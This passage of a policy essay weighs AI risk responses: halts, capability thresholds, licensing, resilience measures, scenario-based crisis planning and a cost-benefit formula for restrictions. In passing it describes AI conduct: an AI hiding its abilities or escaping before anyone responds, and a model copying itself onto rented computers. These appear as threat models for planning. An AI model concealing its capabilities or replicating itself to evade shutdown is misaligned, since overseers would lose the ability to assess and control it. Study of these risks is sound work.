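Even so, a trial like this can change minds in a way the 2022 tournament did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that people's estimates of the danger from AI-assisted biology moved noticeably closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also said that if a future trial had a worse result, with AI making beginners five times as successful, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become about twice as likely.

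This last estimate is still a judgment, but it connects a measurement to a consequence, and a legislature could decide in advance what to do if someone reported a fivefold effect.

### Halting, thresholds and resilience

Supporters of a halt, such as MIRI, think thresholds will trigger too late, because a sufficiently capable AI could hide its abilities or escape before anyone responded. Their policy doesn't depend on a test result, so it has to rest on the general argument about superintelligence. This makes it especially vulnerable to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

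Requiring a licence to develop or distribute powerful AI is less drastic, and the requirement can be tied to a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they group licensing with export controls and bans on open models as "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed is already widespread and that falling costs will make the limits harder to enforce. If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw can also affect every product built on their models, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

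They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, mandatory incident reporting, more technical staff in government, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They think these measures are worthwhile whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a path to superintelligence.

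They would guard against biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, since that works whether an attacker learned the method from an AI, a website or a textbook. The laboratory trial gives this some support, because it left out the task of getting materials. Such controls would still hinder an attacker who had learned the laboratory skills from AI. But if AI makes many more people capable of the later steps, the controls will have to stop many more attempts.

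The resilience programme's support for open models conflicts directly with the fear of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models because they spread power and let more people study AI. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and say that governments should be ready to change course. However, while a government can lift a restriction on open release when the evidence improves, it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

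Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to plan for AI crises without agreeing on their probabilities. A government would list a wide range of crises and work out what it would need in each. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented computers today, the government would need to know who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power that agency would have to shut the machines down. They contrast this approach with the British risk register, which ranked pandemic influenza highest from 2008 to 2020. Britain prepared for influenza and was then unready for a virus that spread through people without symptoms.

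In a small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the researchers tried. They rated only 13 of 65 possible government abilities, mostly by their own judgment, so the ranking is tentative. The pilot also suggested that existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber crises but were much less ready for a loss of control over AI.

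Thresholds also need such preparation. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers publish different thresholds, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and that companies may be tempted to relax their promises under competition. A government that wants to enforce thresholds needs its own testers, access to unreleased models and clear authority to act.

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

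### False alarms and late responses

How strong the evidence must be depends on what the policy costs if the danger turns out not to exist. Let q be the chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, F the cost of restricting a harmless model and M the harm that the restriction would prevent if the model is dangerous. The restriction is worthwhile when

q × M > (1 − q) × F

or, rearranged, when

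q > F/(F + M)

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the restriction is worthwhile once q exceeds 1%. A filter that blocks a few kinds of biology question could easily meet this condition, even though it would annoy some legitimate researchers. If a false alarm is a third as bad as the harm, q has to exceed 25%. A worldwide halt would delay medical and scientific benefits everywhere, so justifying it requires either much stronger evidence or a much larger harm to prevent.

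Thresholds still require someone to estimate the probability q, but q concerns what one existing model can do, so another experiment can correct the estimate. The estimate of M is harder to test. Supporters of a halt set M at extinction, which makes even a costly policy look worthwhile at a low q, and their opponents then ask again where the numbers came from.

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because both tests and responses can be slow. A laboratory trial can take most of a year from its first session to publication, and a government may need longer to hire testers and pass a law. That is a reason to start preparing early, as with Mosca's rule for encryption. Before any model has crossed a threshold, a government can train the testers, secure the laboratories and decide who may order a shutdown, all of which cost little compared with a halt.
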